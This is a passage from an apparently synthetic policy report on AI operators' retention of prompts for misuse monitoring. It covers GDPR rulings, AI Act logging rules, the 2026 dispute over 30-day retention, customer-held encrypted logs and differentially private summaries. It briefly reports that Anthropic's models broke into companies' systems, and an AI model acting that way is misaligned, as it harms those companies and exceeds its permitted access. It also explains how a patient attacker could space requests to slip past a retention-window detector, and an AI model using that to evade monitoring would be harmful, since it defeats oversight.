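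AI operators make copies like this too. An engineer might save a sample of prompts to find out why some answers are slow. Under *Digi*, the operator must delete that sample when the engineer has finished, even if its general policy allows retention for 30 days. The operator may also find it harder to justify making the sample, because prompts can contain sensitive data, whereas the Court noted that nothing in the case suggested Digi's data was sensitive.

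### A record that outlived the public register

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, copied notices from the public insolvency register about people whom a court had released from their remaining debts. The register removed each notice after six months, but SCHUFA kept its copies for three years. Two people asked SCHUFA to delete their notices. It refused, and the regulator in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA.

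In *UF and AB v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the credit agency SCHUFA could not keep notices of debt discharge for longer than the public insolvency register did. German lawmakers had decided that after six months a person's interest in a fresh start outweighed the public's interest in the information. SCHUFA had followed an industry code approved by the regulator, but the Court held that such a code cannot change the GDPR's conditions. If AI companies agreed on a standard retention window, a regulator's approval would not by itself make it lawful.

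The judgment also casts some doubt on storing data just in case. SCHUFA copied notices because a lender might later ask about the person, not because one already had. The Court told the German judges to check whether even the first six months of duplicate storage were strictly necessary. It added that the longer an agency stores such data, the stronger its justification must be.

The SCHUFA case was easier to decide than a case about prompts would be, because German law had already set a retention period for the same data in a public register. Operators have no similar benchmark for prompts. Debt records also count against people when they apply for a loan, while most stored prompts never affect anyone. The ruling is therefore more useful for flagged prompts, which can lead to someone losing an account, than for other prompts.

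### Who owes the duty

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the company that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise a contract, her employer is normally the controller and the model host is the processor. When someone uses ChatGPT at home, OpenAI is the controller.

A processor may act only on the controller's instructions. When the service ends, Article 28 of the GDPR requires the processor to delete or return the data, whichever the controller prefers, and to delete any remaining copies. The only exception is for storage that EU or national law requires. A processor that starts to decide the purposes of any processing becomes a controller for that processing.

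A host that keeps prompts for its own safety checks may therefore become a controller. It could argue that it is still a processor because the customer agreed to monitoring in the contract and some of the monitoring protects the customer from thieves. This argument is fairly convincing for a check that the customer can turn off, but much less so when the host imposes retention on unwilling customers mainly to protect the public. Whether a company is a controller depends more on what it does than on what the contract calls it. Anthropic might also be a controller of prompts that AWS stores, since Anthropic set the retention requirement. How courts would divide responsibility between the two companies is unsettled.

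The answer also matters to customers. A hospital may let a processor handle patients' notes on its instructions, but it needs a separate justification to give the notes to a company that will use them for its own purposes. The Next Web notes that European buyers find storage by the provider awkward to approve under both the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

### Legitimate interests and legal obligations

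A controller needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. Consent would not work for misuse detection because attackers would use their right to withdraw it. Operators that look for misuse will mostly have to rely on legitimate interests.

The Court of Justice of the EU applies three conditions to this ground. The company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Catching attackers clearly meets the first condition.

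Necessity is harder to show. The company fails this test if it could achieve its aim "just as effectively" by less intrusive means. This wording helps operators, because a less intrusive method that catches fewer attackers is not equally effective. But the Court also limits storage to what is strictly necessary, and when the dispute is about how long data is kept, it weighs necessity together with people's rights. An operator would therefore be unlikely to justify storing everybody's prompts for an extra month to catch one more attacker a year.

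The last condition depends on the scale of the processing, its effect on people and what they could reasonably expect. A company that tells users plainly about a 30-day window is in a better position than one that mentions it deep in a contract. The father with Parkinson's disease can't have expected anything, because he doesn't know his daughter used the app.

Under the GDPR, a legal obligation is a ground for keeping personal data only if it comes from EU or member state law. The US court order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats was therefore not enough by itself, and OpenAI would have needed another ground to keep its European users' chats.

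### What a retention statute would change

If a European country required operators to store prompts, operators could rely on that legal obligation as their basis for storing them and would no longer have to balance their interests against each user's. Hosts could keep data after a customer left. Users would lose their right to object, which applies only when a company relies on legitimate interests or a public task. They also could not have their data erased while the law required its storage.

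But a parliament can't make an excessive retention period lawful just by writing it into a statute, because the statute itself must be proportionate. Article 6(3) requires this of any law that creates a retention obligation. The Charter does too, which is why the Court annulled the telephone retention directive. In the SCHUFA case, the Court also said that countries must comply with the GDPR when they set retention periods for public registers.

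### Sensitive data in ordinary prompts

Article 9 of the GDPR may be the most serious legal problem for operators that store everything. It bans processing data about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, sex life and a few other subjects unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, legal claims, data that the person has clearly made public, and a substantial public interest laid down in law, but not a company's legitimate interests.

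The woman with the letter-writing app could consent to the operator storing facts about her own health, but not her father's. The operator can't easily avoid collecting such facts. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that if a company collects a mixture of data that it can't separate, one sensitive item brings all of it under the ban, whether or not the company wanted that item. On a strict reading, this would make an operator's store of all prompts unlawful from the first day, unless a law authorised it.

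Operators can reply that the same reading would outlaw many ordinary services, since people also write about their illnesses in emails and cloud files. That is fair, but those services mostly store text because the user wants it stored, while a safety archive serves the operator's purposes. An operator could reduce the problem by using a classifier to find prompts that contain health information and deleting them early, but attackers might then add a sentence about an illness to every request to get it deleted.

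### Erasure and objection

Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to processing based on legitimate interests for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds to continue. In the SCHUFA case, the Court confirmed that a company without such grounds must delete the data. If the storage was unlawful from the start, the person doesn't need to give reasons related to their situation to have the data deleted.

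The father could also use this right, although he never used the app. An operator would struggle to show compelling grounds for keeping a harmless letter about his working hours. It would have good reason to refuse objections from accounts under investigation, because attackers might object right after an attack to destroy the evidence, but this would not justify refusing everyone's objections.

In practice, these rights do little when prompts are kept only briefly, though they are far more useful when prompts are kept for two years. A company generally has a month to respond to a request, and by then it will usually have deleted a prompt with a 30-day limit. The host may also be unable to find the letter without searching through everyone's prompts, since its usage records name only the app.

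### Minimum periods in the AI Act

By contrast, the EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for logs from systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record "events" automatically. Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) lists the purposes as identifying risks and monitoring the system once it is in use. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system.

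The general duty does not mention prompts. But for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, *Article 12, EU AI Act* specifically requires a log of the input data that led to a match. This suggests that lawmakers chose not to require input logs for other systems.

A regulator could still argue that some events can't be understood without the input. If recruitment software rejects someone because it misread her CV, a log with only a time and a score would not reveal the mistake. But the log could reference the CV in the employer's own files, so the AI operator would not need a second copy. Most high-risk systems can probably comply without storing every prompt, though no guidance discussed here settles this.

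The six-month minimum is also subject to other EU and national law, particularly data protection law, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. An operator can't cite the AI Act to justify storing prompts if a record of events would be enough. These rules usually don't cover an ordinary chatbot, and the host of a recruitment tool is often neither its provider nor its user.

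The duties have not yet started. The original start date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*. In June, EU governments gave final approval to an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

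### Proposed changes and pending guidance

A separate Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR itself. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025, and EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

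The governments rejected a narrower definition of personal data, which might have let operators treat logs without names as outside the law. But they accepted a provision on AI that many of them had opposed in April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb objects that companies could now assume an overriding legitimate interest whenever they use data "in the context of AI". *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal commentary on the Commission's earlier draft, predicted little practical change because companies would still have to assess each case.

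If noyb is right, operators would find it easier to justify storing prompts, but they would still have to justify how long they keep them. In *Digi*, the Court held that the GDPR's principles apply cumulatively, so a company with a valid legal ground must also obey storage limitation. According to White, the governments' new provisions on sensitive data concern biometric checks and AI training, so they may not help with safety logs.

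The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, are writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) predicted a draft soon and possibly a final version by the end of the year.

A regulator may tell a company to set its own retention period and justify it. Europrivacy reports that Italy's data protection authority did this with the airline Emirates, which had to choose retention periods for the medical forms that some passengers fill in and had to delete anything older. Health details in a prompt would raise much the same question of how long to keep them.

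### One operator's three periods

Suppose an operator sells access to its own model in the EU. It has the million accounts and 100 million monthly requests of the earlier example, and it wants to keep three kinds of record:

| | Billing metadata for six months | All prompts and outputs for 30 days | Flagged prompts for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Charging customers and settling disputes | Finding misuse that shows only across requests | Reviewing flags and recognising banned users who return |
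| **Necessity** | Clear while a customer can dispute a bill | Plausible, but needs evidence from the operator's own traffic | Clear for confirmed misuse, weak for false alarms |
| **Less intrusive alternative** | Monthly totals | Live screening, flag counts and storage of flagged text only | Early deletion of flags that a review clears |
| **Verdict** | Lawful | Probably unlawful for an ordinary model, arguable for a dangerous one | Unlawful as a blanket rule, defensible for confirmed misuse |

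An operator can write an invoice from monthly totals, but it needs a record of each request to answer a customer who denies making 200,000 requests one night. It can therefore keep the account, time, model and token counts of each request until the deadline for disputes has passed, and then reduce them to totals. EU telecoms law likewise lets phone companies keep traffic data for billing, as *Case Prokuratuur* explains. Tax law may require the operator to keep invoices for longer. The exact period depends on national law, but the principle is fairly settled. Network addresses, which help the operator find linked accounts, need a separate justification.

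To justify the 30-day store, the operator has to show what the stored text adds. It has a serious argument if its own tests show that counting flags misses many attackers, as in the earlier example where half evaded the classifier, and that searching old text finds most of the ones missed. Without such tests, it cannot show that keeping the text is necessary.

The operator must also justify keeping text for 30 days. It could record how old the text was each time an investigation used any. If 95% of the useful prompts were less than ten days old, the operator would need a special reason to keep everyone's prompts for another 20 days. OpenAI's plan to compare requests without letting its staff read them also weakens the case for a store that staff can open, provided the system works about as well.

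These arguments probably fail for a model that people mainly use for emails and homework. They are much stronger for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, if the operator scans all the text promptly and lets few people read it. Even then, Article 9 might make storing the text unlawful, and this is the largest unsettled question for operators.

A flag gives an operator some reason to keep a prompt because it suggests possible misuse, but most flags in the example are wrong. The classifier produces about 101,000 flags a month, and only about 1,000 of them come from bad requests. After two years, the archive would hold about 2.4 million prompts, 99% of them harmless. Many of the harmless prompts would come from security researchers, doctors and novelists.

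The operator should instead review flags within a few weeks, delete those it clears and keep only confirmed misuse for longer. Review also reduces privacy, since people may have to read some of the prompts, but an automated second check could clear most flags first. Someone whose account the operator has banned could still object to it keeping their data, but the operator would have a good reason to do so because it had confirmed the misuse.

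Article 10 of the GDPR restricts the records private organisations can keep of criminal offences, and it is unclear whether it covers a reviewer's conclusion that a user was probably planning one. The operator also needs evidence to justify keeping records for two years. If banned users who return nearly always do so within six months, two years is too long even for confirmed misuse.

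## How much content operators keep and for how long

An operator that stores request content has to decide which requests to keep and how long to keep them. In the earlier example of 100 million requests a month, an operator that stored everything for 30 days would hold about 100 million requests at any time. One that stored only flagged requests, but kept them for two years, would hold about 2.4 million. The two-year policy exposes far less text, though it is worse for the people it flags by mistake.

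### Which requests to keep

An operator that keeps all request content can search old traffic again, but it also stores every harmless request. Keeping only flagged requests avoids storing most of the harmless ones, but the operator loses the attacks its classifier missed and the ordinary requests that put the flagged ones in context.

A random sample is better for measuring misuse than for catching it. Suppose an operator keeps 1% of requests and an attacker sends 20 bad ones in a month. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is:

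1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰ ≈ 18%

Someone would need at least two of a given attacker's bad requests to notice a pattern, and the chance that the sample contains that many is under 2%. But the sample would hold about 20 of the 2,000 bad requests that all the attackers in the example send each month, and the classifier would have missed about ten of those. A slower, more careful check could look for the missed requests and estimate how much the classifier misses overall. The operator could also sample 1% of accounts and keep everything they send. It would then see a few attacks in full but miss 99 out of 100 attackers.

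Anthropic requires retention only for the models on its Covered Models list, and for those it keeps everything. These are the models that could do the most damage, so the rule does not cover harm done with other models, such as the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in the misuse cases published by Anthropic (2026). The rule can also affect a customer's use of unlisted models, because Anthropic does not offer zero data retention in any workspace where people can use a listed one. A customer that wants listed models, and zero data retention for the others, has to separate the two, which on Microsoft's cloud means creating a second subscription.

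An operator can also keep nothing until an investigator asks it to preserve an account.

### Current terms

These were the main terms for request content in late 2026. The operators keep usage metadata as well.

| Operator and arrangement | Content kept for safety purposes | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default for business customers' programs | Logs of all use, which may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
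| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring | None, but some features still save text | None for safety logs |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention | None, and OpenAI also stops customers from saving responses | None |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Flagged requests and a sample, encrypted and closed to staff unless the law requires review | No separate period |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Flagged requests, which staff may read | No separate period |
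| Anthropic, Covered Models | Everything | At least 30 days, longer for flagged content |
| AWS Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Flagged requests | Up to 30 days |
| AWS Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Everything | Up to 30 days |
| Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, Claude Fable models | Everything, under Anthropic's rule | 30 days |
| DigitalOcean, models it hosts itself | None by default, except policy violations in batch jobs | Up to a year for violations |
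| Cerebras | None | None |

The two Bedrock rows describe the same host, so the difference between them probably comes from the developers' terms. AWS also exempts four OpenAI models from the storage of flagged requests. Anyone can download these models, so an attacker could run them elsewhere. Similarly, Google and Microsoft have to store everything sent to Claude Fable, but for most other models they store prompts only after an automated system has found something suspicious.

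OpenAI's zero retention is conditional. OpenAI can move a particular customer to Private Retention for a given model after giving written notice. It can also impose Safety Retention if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". This is a form of targeted retention, although OpenAI chooses the target.

Anthropic keeps request content for at least 30 days, then deletes it automatically unless there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep it. GitHub (2026), Microsoft's software-hosting company, described this period to its own customers as a maximum, saying Anthropic would keep Fable 5 prompts for "up to" 30 days. Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. OpenAI can also keep content for longer than 30 days when it needs to protect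 its services or other people from harm.

When customers save conversations through one of OpenAI's features, OpenAI keeps them until the customer deletes them. Text from a customer on default terms could therefore stay on OpenAI's servers for years after the safety log expires.

Cerebras, which makes AI chips and runs models on them, comes closest to keeping only metadata. It says the data it keeps are the organisation's name, users' email addresses, and usage metrics such as load and billing data. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, says it does not store inputs or outputs unless a customer turns on a monitoring feature. But its terms for batch jobs, which are large jobs that run in the background, let it retain violating content as evidence for law enforcement.

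DigitalOcean also resells Claude Fable, and it automatically sends those requests to an Anthropic workspace with retention turned on. GitHub, by contrast, made business administrators switch Fable 5 on and acknowledge the retention rule. A DigitalOcean customer who picks Fable from the list of models doesn't have to take those steps, and could easily assume that DigitalOcean's usual policy applies.

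### Suspected child abuse images

OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, even for customers with zero data retention. AWS may also store and review a flagged image, but only to decide whether it is abuse material, and may report it to the authorities. American law requires companies to report apparent abuse material that they find, and treats each report as a request to preserve the material for a year.

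Keeping one file on specific grounds is about as narrow as an operator's content retention gets, but it still harms privacy when the classifier is wrong. A parent might send a medical app a photograph of a child's rash, and a stranger at the model's developer could end up looking at it, even though the app's maker had a zero-retention contract.

### The 2026 dispute over mandatory retention

On 2 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had finished an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 and required 30-day retention on every platform. The rule changed the terms for organisations that had zero data retention, but it did not affect consumers' data because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

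Microsoft's GitHub added Fable 5 to Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day, but left it off by default for business customers and kept the other Claude models under zero data retention. A day later, The Verge reported that Microsoft was limiting its own employees' use of Fable 5, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Microsoft's lawyers were still evaluating the retention terms.

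Many other businesses also refused the model, as did the ARC Prize Foundation. The effect on sales is hard to judge because Anthropic soon suspended Fable 5 for everyone. The US government put export controls on the model on 12 June, and the suspension lasted until 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic admitted that the rule could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". On 19 August, OpenAI, its main competitor, promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models and previewed a system for comparing requests without letting its staff read them. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI noted that customers had to let the provider keep sensitive content to use some recent models.

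The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers keep the 30 days of data on their own cloud infrastructure. Anthropic announced the plan, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, at the start of September. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. On Bedrock, AWS set this exemption to end on 31 December 2026.

The exemption covers only customers' own internal applications, although some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their business customers. The live classifiers still check every request, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, for example after misuse. Anthropic put Fable 5.2 under the same 30-day default in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the new system entered public beta that month. Customers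 could then keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

Anthropic therefore kept its original rule for about twelve weeks, and nobody could use the model for nearly three of them. OpenAI's promise probably added to the pressure but was not the only cause. Reuters' source said that Anthropic had been working on the changes for months and was developing the system with more than 100 customers. Those customers included some of the largest American banks, which any AI company would want to keep.

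Anthropic also conceded less than the headlines suggested. It gave qualifying customers possession of the text but kept the 30-day window, the automated monitoring and the default rule for everyone else. A company acting alone can apparently keep a strict rule for customers with little bargaining power, but it will struggle to impose it on banks and hospitals that can buy from a rival.

The temporary exemption is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that retention was essential. Stolen business keys were one of its main reasons for the rule, yet it was willing not to store text from some businesses for about four months. It may have judged that large, known companies were unlikely to attack anyone and that live checks would be enough for a while. That judgment would be reasonable, but it would also mean the rule had been broader than necessary.

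If every developer had to follow the same rule, none would lose customers by adopting it first. A European law imposing that rule would face the legal problems described earlier, and an agreement among developers would still have to comply with the GDPR.

### What storage costs

Suppose an operator handles a billion requests a day and each takes up 8 kilobytes, or about 2,000 tokens of English. Thirty days of content would come to:

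1,000,000,000 × 8 KB × 30 = 240 terabytes

Requests from AI agents can be much longer because they carry files, tool results and earlier steps. At 400 kilobytes each, the same number of requests would take up 12 petabytes, or 12,000 terabytes. The costs below assume a price of $25 per terabyte per month, with no backup copies:

| Retention window | At 8 KB per request | At 400 KB per request |
|---|---|---|
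| 7 days | 56 TB, $1,400 a month | 2.8 PB, $70,000 a month |
| 30 days | 240 TB, $6,000 a month | 12 PB, $300,000 a month |
| 180 days | 1.44 PB, $36,000 a month | 72 PB, $1.8 million a month |

An operator with a billion requests a day can easily afford any of the storage costs given for short requests. Keeping one 8-kilobyte request for a month costs about $0.0000002, while the letter in the earlier example cost $0.0053 to write. Even the 180-day cost for agents is probably manageable for a company with billions in revenue.

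The agent figures are also too high if the operator avoids storing the same text twice. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, adding 8 kilobytes of text at each and resending all the earlier text. Its prompts total 10,200 kilobytes, but only 400 kilobytes of that is new, so the operator could store the whole task in about 4% of the space.

Scanning the text costs far more than storing it. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens for a small model, reading a billion short requests a day would cost $200,000 a day, while storing them for 30 days would cost $200 a day. This gives an operator a financial reason to keep everything and check only a fraction. A cheap first scan can reduce the cost of checking, as when Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts and had Claude review only 2% of them.

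Storage therefore costs a large operator too little to be a good argument against retention, or to give the operator much reason to delete anything. Smaller companies may worry more about the cost of securing the text and answering legal demands for it, which smaller files would not reduce much. Under Anthropic's new system, customers that hold their own data pay their cloud provider for storing, reading and moving it.

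### Why 30 days

Anthropic has explained why it needs to retain data for a time, but not why it chose 30 days rather than seven or 180. In June, it said the data would help it defend against new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. In September, it wrote that detection required storage for "a meaningful period of time".

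No operator has published a test that compares these periods. The internal report Anthropic finished in April may contain one, but Anthropic has announced only that the report exists. Convention may explain the choice of 30 days better than testing does. OpenAI keeps its default logs for 30 days, and it was already erasing deleted chats within 30 days when the newspapers sued it.

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose an attacker sends m revealing requests, spread evenly over T days, and a program must see k of them together to recognise the attack. A window of W days holds about m × W / T of them at any time, so the operator needs:

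W ≥ k × T / m

If the attacker sends 20 such requests over 30 days and the program needs five, the window must be at least 7.5 days, so a week is slightly too short and 30 days is more than enough. If the attacker spreads the same 20 requests over 180 days, the window must be at least 45 days, and 30 days is too short. Operators publish their windows, so a patient attacker can work out how far apart to space the requests. The operator could respond by keeping a count of flags for longer than the text, provided its classifier flags at least some of the requests.

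The published cases don't settle how long operators should keep content. A 30-day window would have covered the three weeks in which a criminal affiliate used one stolen key, and nearly all of the month in which an activist used several. But seven days of content from either campaign might have been enough to show that a stranger was using the keys. Anthropic's own models broke into companies' systems between January and April, but Anthropic didn't find the incidents until July and August. Under a 30-day limit, those transcripts would have been deleted before anyone searched them. Anthropic could also have searched sooner, so these incidents support scanning content promptly at least as much as storing it for a long time.

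An operator with a set of confirmed attacks could fairly easily test how long it needs to keep text by running its detector on each case with everything older than seven days hidden, then repeating the test with 14, 30 and 180 days. If the detector found 95 of 100 attacks with a week of text and 96 with a month, the extra three weeks would be hard to defend. Until an operator publishes such a test, there is reasonable support for keeping some text longer than a single session, but very little for 30 days in particular.

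### Preservation on request

Under section 2703(f) of the US Stored Communications Act, a government agency can tell a provider to preserve the records and other evidence it already holds while investigators seek a court order or warrant. The agency doesn't need a judge's approval to do this. The provider keeps a copy for 90 days, which the agency can extend by another 90, and investigators can see it only once they have the required legal authority. The act covers communications and remote computing services, so some of the doubts about whether the rest of the statute applies to AI operators also apply to this section.

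The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to have a similar power. Article 16 covers orders to preserve specified computer data for up to 90 days, and countries may allow renewals. Article 29 lets one country ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days, which helps when the victim and the operator are in different countries. Article 17 lets authorities quickly obtain enough traffic data to identify the other service providers that carried a communication. If courts applied Article 17 to AI, it could help investigators trace a request from a reseller such as DigitalOcean to the company that ran the model.

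Preservation affects far fewer people than general retention because it starts with a particular account or incident. Its main weakness is that the operator can't preserve what it has already deleted. Suppose someone uses an AI model on 3 March to plan an attack. The victim discovers the attack on 20 April, and the police send a preservation request the same day. An operator that deletes content after 30 days lost the conversation on 2 April. If it keeps usage metadata for 90 days, the police can still learn which account was active, but not what its owner asked. With zero data retention, the conversation would have been gone before the attack began. The text would survive only if a classifier had flagged it and the operator kept flagged requests for longer.

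A preservation request works much better when the suspicion comes early, for example when one AI company warns another about a user it has just banned. In the US, the request covers only records that exist when it arrives, and the Department of Justice has advised investigators not to use it for records that a provider has yet to create. If an operator doesn't store the text of a suspect's requests, a preservation request will not make it start. The operator would have to do so under its own terms, as OpenAI can with Safety Retention, or investigators would need a different and usually more demanding legal power, such as a wiretap order.

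## Storing content where the operator cannot read it

An operator that compares requests over several weeks needs the text to be stored somewhere, but its staff do not need to be able to read it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a system in which software searches stored requests for misuse while the customer holds the records, the key to them, or both. Some older designs keep only summaries of many conversations, or a short code that can later confirm what a text contained. Another runs the whole service on hardware whose owner cannot see the data it processes.

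A customer comparing these designs would want to know who can decrypt the text, who reviews flags, and what a court could obtain and from whom. The public would also want to know what happens if the customer misuses the model.

### A key that the customer holds and the operator uses

Both companies' systems can use customer-managed keys. OpenAI says that in its business products, a data key encrypts the text and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key never leaves the customer's account with a cloud provider. To read a record, OpenAI's software sends the encrypted data key to the customer's key service, which decrypts the key and returns it. The software then uses it to decrypt the text.

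The customer can cut OpenAI off by withdrawing its permission to use the key service, and a thief who copies OpenAI's disks gets nothing readable. Customers can also see when the operator uses the key. With Anthropic's version, the customer's cloud provider logs every such operation, according to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*

But the operator's software can still read the text. OpenAI lets customers add their own restrictions only if OpenAI can still call the key service to encrypt and decrypt. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a promise that employees can't see the data is different from a promise that the company's systems can't. The key log would show that a program opened a record at 3 a.m., but not what the program did with the text.

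### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Private Safety Processing is for businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models and have zero data retention. The fullest public account from outside OpenAI of how it works is *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, in which the consultancy Convective summarises OpenAI's implementation guide.

When a safety classifier refers a request for further review or a sampling rule picks it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, with an expiry date 30 days later. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a pointer to the record, but no copy. If the customer has turned on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record.

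Automated review then looks for patterns across related interactions. When it finds one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to restrict the account. The customer investigates using its own records and may send OpenAI some of the text to appeal or to explain what its staff were doing.

"Zero data retention" can therefore mean up to 30 days of records in the customer's own account. Suppose the letter-writing app in the earlier example used this system, and a classifier wrongly referred the letter about the father with Parkinson's disease. The app's maker, which may have promised its users that it kept no letters, would now have an encrypted copy of one. It would have to secure the copy, mention it in its privacy policy and perhaps produce it in court.

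The system stores far fewer requests than a rule that keeps everything. In the earlier example of 100 million requests a month, the classifier flags about 101,000. If the sampling rule picked 1% of requests (an invented figure), customers would together hold about 1.1 million flagged and sampled requests. Like any system that stores only flagged and sampled requests, this one does not keep most of what the classifier misses.

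OpenAI has also developed a version, Private Retention, that keeps the content on OpenAI's own servers. In the August preview, customers would control the keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy. But the current terms allow human review where the law requires it. This suggests that OpenAI could open the encrypted logs if it had to, which would make Private Retention a weaker protection than keeping records in the customer's account.

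According to Convective, OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September 2026. By late November, OpenAI's terms listed it as an option, but customers still needed OpenAI's approval for zero data retention and had to set up the storage themselves.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system keeps more text. Its automated monitoring analyses a rolling window of traffic, and the 30-day requirement for its most capable models still applies, so the customer apparently stores ordinary requests as well as suspicious ones. The software can then compare a strange request with the account's usual activity, which might help detect a stolen key. But each customer also has to protect a complete month of its staff's conversations.

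Customers choose separately whether to store the data in their own cloud account, use their own encryption keys, and have fully automated review. A bank that chose all three would hold the text and the key, and no Anthropic employee would review its conversations. If a company chose only the keys, its text would presumably stay on Anthropic's servers.

The software scans for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic says flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff handle them. Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer at Wells Fargo, said in Anthropic's announcement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

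There are good reasons besides privacy to let customers review their own flags. A reviewer at Anthropic may be unable to tell an attacker from a tester hired by a bank, but the bank can look up the name. Many of Anthropic's customers also handle privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, which only people with the right training or clearance may see.

Reports differ on how much control customers have over deletion. The Stack reported that customers could store the data under their own retention policies, but other coverage described a fixed 30-day period. If customers could choose to keep data for only three days, the system would lose much of its ability to find slow attacks.

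The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, commenting on OpenAI's preview, thought that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold only the alert, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). About a week later, Anthropic announced its own system and moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. It may have gone further, because its announcement does not mention Anthropic receiving any signal when the software flags a customer.

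Anthropic's sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes a phased rollout to eligible customers, with the goal of broad availability in the autumn. At the start of December, the rollout was still in public beta and the temporary exemption described earlier had not ended.

### Summaries of many conversations

An operator can also learn about misuse from groups of conversations, without staff reading individual ones. Anthropic introduced one such system, Clio, in 2024. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. A program turns the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones, and a model then writes a title and summary for each group. Anthropic drops groups that are too small, and a final automated check looks for any remaining private details. In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of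 topics with 94% accuracy.

Clio also revealed misuse by a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. The pattern across accounts broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Anthropic could use the summaries to detect this misuse because it could still trace them to particular accounts, which a purely aggregate system would not allow.

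Clio's privacy depends on a model following instructions well, and nobody can prove that it always will. Google researchers tried to supply a proof in 2025 with a system called Urania, which uses differential privacy. A program M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Differential privacy makes it hard for someone who reads the results to tell whether a particular record was in the data. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny probability that the guarantee fails. Urania adds random noise when it groups conversations and when it counts the keywords it extracts from them. A model then writes the summary from only those keywords.

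The cost is detail. Suppose an operator counts each account once, under a single topic, and publishes only topics whose noisy count is high enough. With the standard form of noise, the threshold must be at least:

1 + ln(1 / 2δ) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the threshold is about 19 accounts. A topic with 10,000 accounts would appear with a count off by one or two. If five accounts were discussing how to spread a virus, the chance of their topic appearing would be less than one in a million. The operator can lower the threshold only by weakening the privacy guarantee. Urania found a similar trade-off, with less detailed topics at stronger privacy settings.

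The privacy guarantee is designed to hide what any one person contributed, so it protects a small group of attackers about as much as a small group of patients. Private summaries can show an operator that spam is increasing or that its classifier keeps flagging nurses, but they are unsuitable for finding a particular attacker.

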